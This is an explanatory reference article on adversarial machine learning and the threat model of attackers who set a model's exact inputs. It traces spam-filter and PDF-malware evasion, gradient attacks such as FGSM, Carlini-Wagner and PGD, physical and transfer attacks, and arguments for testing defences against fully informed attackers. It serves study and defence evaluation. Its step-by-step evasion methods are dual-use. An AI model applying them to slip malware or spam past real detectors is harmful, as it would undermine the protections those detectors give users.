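# Attackers who control a machine-learning model's exact inputs: the insider threat model and how it decides which defences are tested

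## What it means for an attacker to control a model's exact inputs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024. Much of this work assumes that the attacker has exact input control, meaning the attacker can set every value the model receives, down to the single pixel or byte, with no camera or microphone in between. Many papers also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, but an attacker can have that knowledge without exact input control, or the reverse.

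### Models, gradients and adversarial examples

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), write the function as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights. The input is also a list of numbers. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, the list has 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the correct answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for inputs that weren't in the training data. An image classifier typically returns a probability for each possible class.

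The loss is the size of the gap. A gradient lists the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each adjustable number changes. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker who holds the weights can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and nudge each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The altered picture is an adversarial example if the model's answer changes but a person would still give the old one. In the notation above, the attacker looks for a small change r that makes h(x + r) a class of the attacker's choosing.

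A highly accurate model can still be badly wrong on inputs an attacker chooses. Papernot and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee in learning theory covers only the expected loss, an average over data like the training data. Errors in regions where ordinary data seldom fall have little effect on that average, but an attacker can steer an input into one of those regions.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

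Whether an adversarial example is a security problem depends on who could have made and delivered it. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights or replace the picture with a different one.

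An attacker trying to fool a model may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author, for example, needs a malicious program to pass as benign and has no use for the reverse error.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, draw the line between the other two parts plainly: knowledge is what the attacker has access to or knows about, capability is what the attacker can alter. For images, papers usually cap the capability with a perturbation budget, written ε. The altered input x′ must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance. Under the common choice called ℓ∞, no single pixel value may move by more than ε, so that with ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 the attacker may shift every one of the 150,528 values by up to eight steps. Carlini and colleagues give the resulting measure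 of robustness as the average, over inputs x with true labels y, of the worst loss L an attacker can cause within the budget:

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here f is the model. Researchers usually cannot compute that maximum exactly, so they approximate it by running the best attacks they have. Many papers then report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

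The budget limits how far the attacker may move each value, but within that range the attacker can set every value exactly. Carlini and colleagues call this direct access to the model's input features "a common, often implicit, assumption" of the research. Constraints other than distance can also be sensible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes settings in which an altered portrait need only remain recognisable as the same person, or malware need only keep working.

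A threat model can be clearly defined without being realistic. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) treats the two separately, since the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may have no bearing on real attackers.

### From the scene to the model

*SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), divides the path of a camera image into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Light from a stop sign, for example, passes through one or more lenses in the car's camera onto an array of light-sensitive elements. These cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of filters covers them, most often with one red, one blue and two green filters to each block of four. A circuit reads the array, line by line in many sensors, and converts the measurements into digital values. The sensor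 chip may correct defective pixels and remove some noise before it sends the image down a cable as a data stream.

An image signal processor sits at the other end. It fills in the colours that the filters left out at each pixel, reduces the number of bits, adjusts colour and tone, and scales or crops the picture for the next stage. Sometimes it also compresses the image, which loses detail. The model receives its list of numbers only after this processing.

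An attacker can interfere with this path at any layer. In the street, a sticker on the sign or a projected image changes the light the camera collects, but so do distance, angle and weather, which the attacker does not choose. At the camera itself, researchers have used sound to disturb movable lenses, electromagnetic interference to distort what the sensor records, and controlled light to draw stripes across images that the sensor reads line by line. One of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed describes an attack that injects manipulated image data into the connection between the camera and the processing device.

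That last attacker writes digital values but falls slightly short of exact input control, because the signal processor will still transform the injected data and the attacker must predict how. Exact control requires writing values after the processor, directly to the model's input.

In other systems, no sensor is involved. A malware scanner reads the bytes that the malware author wrote, and a chatbot receives the characters its user typed. But a scanner may first convert the file into features, such as counts or flags. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can find such features hard to reverse-engineer in malware detection and language modelling. An attacker may therefore control every byte of a file but have only a rough idea of the numbers the model receives.

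Papernot and colleagues similarly distinguish direct manipulation of the model's inputs from indirect manipulation, which has to survive every earlier stage of the pipeline. They conclude that attacks that start in the physical domain need "adapted, often larger, perturbations". These attacks, made by changing the scene or the sound, are called physical attacks.

### Crossing knowledge with control

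Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about it, including the architecture, the weights and any defence around them. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, for instance when the attacker knows the model but doesn't know that a defence protects it. With query access, which many papers call black-box, the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the winning label. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by trial, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

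An attacker can also craft adversarial examples without any access to the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute adversarial examples, and then uses them on the real system. This works because separately trained models often make the same mistakes. NIST classifies transfer attacks as black-box, and some versions query the target to label the substitute's training data. The table below has a separate row for transfer attacks in which the attacker never queries the target.

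| What the attacker knows | Sets exact values | Can only change the scene |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: model, weights and defence | Uses the model's own gradients to alter the pixels of a stored photograph | Designs spectacle frames against a known face-recognition model, prints them and wears them |
| Grey-box: the model but not the defence | Computes pixel changes on the undefended model and submits them to the defended one | Designs a sticker for a known road-sign detector without knowing how the car filters its images |
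| Query access: inputs and outputs only | Mutates a malicious file and keeps the variants that a detector scores as less suspicious | Tries on wigs in front of an online identity check |
| Transfer only: no access to the target | Trains a substitute malware detector on similar data and adds features to a PDF until it passes | Prints an adversarial image made on one model and shows it to a phone app that runs another |

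The road-sign sticker in the grey-box row is a made-up example. The wig example comes from an unemployment-fraud case that US federal prosecutors described in 2022, and the other examples come from published research. Papernot and colleagues made a similar grid in 2016 that separated attackers with full access to the input from those who could act "through pipeline only". Their grid listed only one paper on fooling a model without access to its internals or direct access to its input, and that was the paper with the phone app.

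The attacker knows less in each lower row of the table. Carlini and colleagues observe that a defence which holds against a white-box attacker also holds against one with less knowledge, but not the reverse. No such rule connects the two columns. An attacker who can set any pixel is still limited by the budget ε, and a sticker changes a small patch of the image by far more than a typical ℓ∞ budget allows. A model that withstands tiny changes everywhere may therefore still fail to recognise a sign with a sticker on it. However, Carlini and colleagues hold that a model which fails under small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats as well.

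### The word "insider"

In *What happens if a hacker manages to mess up an artificial intelligence*, a Federal News Network radio interview from about January 2022, the computer scientist Bruce Draper used the word "insider" for attackers in the left-hand column. Draper then managed GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that was developing defences against such attacks and tools for evaluating them.

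The interviewer, Tom Temin, first raised the insider threat, suggesting that someone inside an organisation could feed a system bad data. Draper agreed but used the term more broadly, for people who "can get to the data stream" and change the images or other input. According to Federal News Network's transcript, Draper also described physical attacks, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data while developers are still building the model. Draper said that academic projects before GARD had mostly assumed the insider scenario, "where someone can play with the exact inputs". DARPA's *GARD* page similarly describes the field as research on imperceptible changes to a model's inputs.

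In security, an insider usually means an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access, often with good knowledge of the system. Draper's insider needs neither legitimate access nor that knowledge. Asked about uses beyond vision, Draper imagined a system that analyses financial records, where an attacker "has to get access to the database". A clerk with permission to edit the records would qualify, and so would a thief with the clerk's password, even if neither knew that a model processes the records, let alone what its weights are. By contrast, a stranger who downloads a publicly released model knows all its weights. But if a company runs that model behind a camera on its own premises, the stranger can influence the model's input only by changing what the camera sees.

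The literature adds to the confusion by using similar terms for access to a model and access to its inputs. Papernot and colleagues describe an "internal adversary" in a company's intrusion-detection system, whose strength comes from access to the model. Their weaker adversary is an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic. In this reference, "insider" follows Draper and means anyone who can reach the data stream feeding a model.

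### Where the assumption sits in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, among other things. They list six capabilities: training data control, model control, testing data control, source code control, a limit on control over training labels, and query access. Exact input control falls under testing data control, the power to alter the samples a deployed model receives. Query access also includes it in most cases, since someone who submits an image to an online service usually chooses its pixels.

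None of the six capabilities describes how precisely the attacker controls the input. The taxonomy grades knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but it has no similar scale for precision, which can range from setting exact input values to placing a sticker that might be seen in the rain. It lists physical attacks as a type of white-box attack, alongside methods that edit pixels directly.

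For generative models such as chatbots, the taxonomy comes closer to making this distinction. It separates query access, which a person has when typing a prompt, from resource control, which is the ability to alter a web page or document that the model will read later. An attacker may choose every character on a web page, but the application determines which passages are fetched and what text surrounds them. This retrieval step sits between the attacker and the model, much as the image processor does in a car.

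Many defence papers test against the attacker in the table's top-left cell, who has full knowledge and controls the exact inputs. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify them as a way to probe the worst case. For Carlini and colleagues, the guiding principle for any threat model is that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that work meant to inform security should capture the essential properties of a realistic threat. It remains an open question whether a defence must be tested against an attacker with exact inputs when a camera, a login or a locked server room keeps every likely attacker away from them.

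## How research came to assume exact input control, and the attacks it produced

Researchers first assumed exact input control in work on spam filtering. The assumption was nearly true there, because a spammer writes every word of the message that the filter reads. Researchers later made the same assumption about malicious documents and then about photographs, although a camera often sits between the attacker and the model. The best-known attacks came from the work on photographs.

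### Spam filters and malicious documents

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of adversarial machine learning, lists work going back to *Adversarial Classification* (2004), in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues model spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The review calls it a misconception that the field began in 2014.

The filter in this game uses naive Bayes, then the usual method for filtering spam. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who earns a reward if the message gets through. The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, each at a cost of 1, for a reward of 20, so it can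 add up to 20 words before the cost exceeds the reward. To choose them, the spammer needs only a list of words ranked by how typical they are of legitimate mail, and works down from the top.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. At one setting, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter still missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew every word's score. They took that assumption from game theory and conceded that it was unlikely to hold in practice, though they thought each side could roughly guess the other's parameters.

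In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called perfect knowledge of the spam filter "unrealistic". Their spammer instead learns about the filter by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which ones arrive. More than half the time, the resulting disguise needed at most 17% more changes to the message than the minimum possible. Lowd and Meek still assumed exact control of the input, letting the spammer submit any combination of features. They called this "an idealization", since an attacker may not know how the features are computed.

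Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, paid more attention to what an attacker can do to a file. They observed that most earlier work let the attacker change every feature at will and limited only the number or total cost of the changes. That is wrong for PDF files, because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. Their malware detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, so they let the attacker raise the counts but never lower them, up to a maximum of d_max additions.

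They tested two levels of knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained detector. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows only the features and the type of detector, and trains a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real one. In both cases the attacker uses gradient descent to lower the detector's score, and if a step goes past d_max, the algorithm moves the file back to the edge of the allowed region. Attackers with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Those with limited knowledge did only slightly worse.

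Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls almost immediately. When they added a term that pulled the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack could make progress again.

The paper also has an introductory example, in which the attack makes a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. The picture is a list of 784 brightness values, and the attacker can raise or lower any of them, within a limit on the total change. The example has no rule like the one for PDFs, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker got access to the picture.

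### The move to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on deep neural networks that classify images. Their paper was mainly about how neural networks behave, and they set up the problem accordingly. Given a picture x and a wrong label t, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network label it t, while keeping every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

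That problem is hard to solve directly, because a network's answer flips suddenly from one label to another. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c times the size of the change plus the loss for the label t, where c is a constant. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, and searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful change. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not see the difference between the original and altered pictures. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately.

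The only restriction on the attacker here was that the result had to be a valid picture. The spammer had to keep a sales pitch intact and the malware author had to keep a file working, but the attacker altering a photograph only had to cause an error. Later papers kept this version of the problem and set a numerical limit on the size of the change.

### The optimisation problem and its norms

The usual form of the problem, for one picture x with correct label y, is:

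maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the worst-case loss from the robustness measure given earlier, where δ lists the change to each input value. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a list of numbers. Szegedy and colleagues had instead specified the error and looked for the smallest change that would cause it. Both forms remain in use.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three norms in wide use for images:

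- ℓ0 counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Biggio and colleagues used a fourth norm, ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. It suited PDFs because there it counts the added keywords. For a three-pixel greyscale image whose pixels change by 0.3, −0.4 and 0, the ℓ0 norm is 2, ℓ1 is 0.7, ℓ2 is 0.5 and ℓ∞ is 0.4.

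The choice of norm decides which attackers the problem describes, because which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, a faint change across the whole picture, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031. The change to one value is therefore the smaller of the two under ℓ2, but about 32 times larger than the faint shift under ℓ∞.

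### One step: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method. It works under the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Run the picture through the model and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the model to get the gradient with respect to the input values.
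3. Keep only the sign of each number in it: +1 where raising the value would raise the loss, −1 where lowering it would.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
5. Cut back any value that has gone past pure black or pure white.

In symbols, leaving out the last step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives a linear approximation of the loss near x. Under this approximation, changing one input value by δᵢ adds gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient for that value. Since each δᵢ can be at most ε in either direction, the attacker raises the loss most by moving every value by the full ε in the direction that increases it. Values with tiny gradients move as far as values with large ones, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately.

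Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A more powerful neural network got 89.4% wrong and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. The researchers also fooled GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

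### What exact control is worth

A linear model makes it easy to see why so small a change can do so much. Suppose the model multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. If the attacker chooses each sign to match or oppose the weight, every input moves the total in the same direction, and the score moves by

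3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose the changes are just as large but their signs are random. About half push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical movement (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

If the original score was 0.5, the chosen signs lower it to −0.46, and the model no longer detects the sign in the picture. Random signs leave the score near 0.5. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and would make the picture look about equally grainy, but the chosen signs have about 55 times the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score can move by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore move the score further when there are more inputs, even though ε stays the same.

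The example also shows roughly how much an attacker who knows all the weights loses without control over each value. An attacker might be able to change the picture only in blocks of two by two pixels, shifting all four values of a given colour by the same amount. If the signs of the weights are scattered at random, some of the four will need to go up and others down, and the best total the attacker can expect falls from 0.96 to about 0.36. An attacker who can only brighten or darken the whole picture gets about 0.017, no better than random noise. Neighbouring weights in real image models often resemble each other, so coarse control would usually reduce the total by less than this.

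Experiments on real networks show a similar gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, enough to make them hard for a person to read, and a network still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

It is less settled whether deep networks fail for the same reason as linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, since designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks whose output is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. If the explanation were strictly right, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a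 random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

An earlier result from Carlini and Wagner seems to conflict with this. They followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the network's score for the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, because the score can rise steadily along a path that crosses many pieces if those pieces slope in similar directions. The strict version of the explanation fails, but a one-step attack needs only a roughly steady rise.

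### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner went back to the form of the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had used and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where g is zero or less exactly when the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The version of g that they settled on takes the model's highest score for any other label and subtracts its score for the chosen one. The attack therefore pushes until the chosen label takes the lead, then spends its effort on shrinking the change. A large c makes the search rush towards any error, however visible, and a small c leaves the picture almost as it was. In their comparison of different versions of g, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each picture and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. The best and worst versions differed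 by a factor of three in quality, and the worst was the one that earlier papers had most often suggested.

Carlini and Wagner's changes were so small that rounding, which earlier researchers could mostly ignore, became a problem. An image file stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimisation works with fractions, so its results must be rounded. Rounding rarely matters at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 brightness levels, but it can weaken an attack that makes much smaller changes. To correct for this, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time among the nearby whole numbers, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. In one case they made Inception v3, a published photograph classifier, give wrong answers by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level. Such an attack depends heavily on the model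 receiving the attacker's exact numbers.

Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker's knowledge included complete access to the network. They called this "conservative and realistic" because an attacker without access can often train a substitute and transfer the attack. They said less about how the altered picture would reach the model. To show that self-driving cars were at risk, they cited an experiment in which adversarial pictures still worked after someone photographed them, but they ran all their own attacks on stored images.

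### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method trusts the slope at the starting point for the whole distance ε. If the loss curves on the way, the attack can overshoot. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Researchers were already doing this by 2016, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of a general account of attack and defence. They identified the method as projected gradient descent, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. In symbols, with step size α:

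xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ the allowed region is a box around the original picture, and projection moves each out-of-range value to the nearest end of its range. Under ℓ2 the region is a ball, and projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

Take a picture with only two pixels, both at brightness 0.50, and let ε be 0.10. The allowed region is a square in which each pixel can lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Write u for the change to the first pixel and v for the change to the second, and suppose the loss rises by

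10u + 4v − 50v²

The gradient of the loss is (10, 4 − 100v), so brightening the first pixel always raises the loss, while brightening the second raises it only until v reaches 0.04 and then lowers it.

At the start, v is 0, so both parts of the gradient are positive. The fast gradient sign method moves both pixels up by the full 0.10, to (0.60, 0.60), and the loss rises by 0.90.

Projected gradient descent with α = 0.06 starts in the same direction, but its first step ends at (0.56, 0.56), where the loss has risen by 0.66. The gradient there is (10, −2), because the second pixel was raised too far. The next step therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second, giving (0.62, 0.50). The first pixel is now outside its range, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the loss has risen by 1.00, more than the one-step attack achieved with the same budget. The largest rise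 in the square is 1.08, at (0.60, 0.54), and smaller steps would get closer to it.

A real picture has thousands of dimensions and the loss may have many separate peaks, so an attack could easily get stuck on a low one. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random points inside the box for each of five test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

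They conjectured from this that no attacker relying on gradients alone, which they called a "first-order adversary", would do much better than projected gradient descent, and that a model able to withstand that method would withstand all such attackers. The evidence is suggestive for the networks they tried, but a failed attack can't prove that no successful one exists, and they acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated points of higher loss.

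Mądry and colleagues also made the attack part of training. They sought the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has changed each input to raise the loss as much as possible within ε, so each training step first runs the attack. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. The assumed attacker was now used to train the defence as well as test it, so a different choice of attacker would have produced a different model.

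### Why stored pictures made the assumption easy

Researchers could test these attacks without a camera because MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of image files. The researcher computes the gradient with the same software that trains networks, adds the resulting change to the stored pixel values, and passes the altered image back to the model. The attacker in these experiments therefore has the same exact control over the input as the researcher.

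Published models made the white-box half of the assumption just as convenient. Carlini and Wagner downloaded a trained Inception v3 for their ImageNet experiments. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used several trained networks from a public library. After their own defended model won the first round of a competition, they released it so that anyone could attack it with full knowledge of the weights. The attacks also became easy to obtain. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a software package that runs the fast gradient sign method with a single function call. The user supplies the pictures and ε, and can choose whether to clip the results to the valid range.

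Shared files also made results comparable. Two groups that use the same test pictures, norm and ε can compare their percentages directly, whereas results from printed pictures also depend on the printer, camera, lighting and distance. In 2019, *Adversarial camera stickers* reported that work on physical attacks still lacked baselines and feasible threat models that held up in reality. Convenience probably did more than any argument to make exact control the standard assumption. Papers that relied on it often defended their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge at some length, but tended not to discuss the attacker's direct access to the input.

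*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) pointed out that all earlier work on neural networks had let the attacker supply input directly to the model. That assumption suited spam filters and malware detectors, but not systems that receive their input from cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) made the same criticism of the faster attack algorithms that had followed Szegedy and colleagues, all of which assumed "digital-level" access. By 2019 there was substantial work on printed pictures, stickers and manufactured objects, but *Adversarial camera stickers* still described most studies as "purely digital".

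### What the budget was meant to stand for

In the work on spam, the limit on changes reflected how much they weakened the attacker's message. Lowd and Meek start from the email that makes the spammer's best sales pitch. Each word added or disguised makes it a little less effective, so the spammer has a reason to stay close to the original.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave ε a different meaning. They first justified it by the precision of the equipment. An ordinary image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes that small. But their main experiments on MNIST used ε = 0.25, about 64 times larger. They justified this value on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose the allowed changes to capture "perceptual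 similarity", meaning that the original and altered pictures should look alike to a person.

This second meaning lets researchers count errors without relabelling millions of altered pictures by hand, because the original label should still be correct if ε is small enough. ε must also stay below 0.5. At that value the attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no model could be expected to tell them apart.

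The budget is a crude measure of what people see, though. Carlini and Wagner said that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to say which was best. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left makes almost no difference to a viewer, but it changes the pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255.

The ℓ∞ budget also excludes the stickers and patterned spectacle frames that *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) considers. In the linear model from earlier, an attacker who repaints an eight-by-eight-pixel square of a mid-grey picture can change 192 values by up to 0.5 each. This shifts the score by as much as 0.96, the same as the faint change to all 3,072 values. The square covers one-sixteenth of the picture, but a change of 0.5 is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

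The formula excludes wholly new inputs. It starts from a picture x that the attacker must stay close to, and in most experiments x is the next image in the test set. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past an upload filter can take a different photograph, crop it or draw over it, and the result need not resemble any particular original. Tramèr and colleagues used the ℓ∞ budget in their own experiments. They called it the "standard model" and added that robustness within it "is of course not an end-goal for secure ML".

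## The case for testing defences against the best-informed attacker

In a series of papers, Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye, David Wagner, Florian Tramèr, Milad Nasr and their co-authors have argued that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has as much time and computing power as the attack needs. Most of their reasons concern the attacker's knowledge, and their separate case for giving the attacker exact control of the input is weaker.

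### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can quickly change a leaked key, but if it relies on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once the design leaks.

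In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers and called it "open design". Shostack's blog post about their principles, *Friday Star Wars*, quotes the rule that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers". An open design also lets many reviewers look for flaws without weakening the protection.

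Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. The defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot work it out from the system's outputs. For example, the system may draw new random numbers for each input, but it may not add the same secret random vector to every output, because an attacker could recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) designed a defence that similarly combines a public algorithm with a secret key.

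A model's weights fit these conditions badly, because replacing them means training the model again, and an attacker with query access can often train a substitute that makes similar mistakes. Even so, people who hold this view do not insist that every attacker must have the weights. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask that a threat model "at the very least" assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and has query access. Secrecy can also help in some cases. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that defenders do better against transfer attacks if they hide whether their model has a defence. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) interprets Kerckhoffs as warning against secrecy as the main protection, which still allows secrecy as one measure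 among several.

The principle covers only what the attacker knows, so it gives no reason to grant exact control of the input.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

Carlini and colleagues also appeal to the general scientific standard that some possible experiment must be able to contradict a claim. Athalye and colleagues give an example that meets this standard, the claim that a model keeps 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone with the model can try to refute this by changing pictures within that limit until the model's accuracy falls below 90%.

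The attacker must also stay within the defence's stated limits. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues would count it as a break only if it also stays within the ℓ2 limit. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to defences that try to stop competitors from training on a model's outputs. Without stated threat models, nobody can compare two such defences, because their designers may have had different attackers in mind.

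Falsifiability alone doesn't require a strong attacker. An experiment could also refute the claim that a defence works against people who have never heard of it. The reason to test against a strong attacker is that robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call "a negative goal", meaning that the defence succeeds only if no attack within the threat model works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore needs only one method that works, while the defender has to rule out all of them. Experiments cannot rule out every attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most an empirical test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is informative only if the testers tried hard to break it.

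### Attacks that come after the defence

A defender usually has to commit to a design before attackers start working on it, so Athalye and colleagues want a defence to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones.

The order of moves is especially clear when people defend themselves against face recognition by altering their own photographs before posting them. Once a photograph is online, its owner can't improve the alteration, but a company can still filter it out or retrain its system. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that success against an opponent who doesn't know about the protection is little evidence that it will work against one who does.

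Existing attacks are a poor guide to future ones because researchers tuned them to earlier defences. A new defence may stop them through gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the model's errors in place. An attacker who knows about the masking can estimate the gradients from queries or choose a different loss function. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes every practical attack as a stand-in for the worst case, so a defence can score well by exploiting the stand-in's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues add that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a particular defence, cannot be automated and take manual work for each new defence. The main evidence for these claims is the many published defences that later attacks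 broke.

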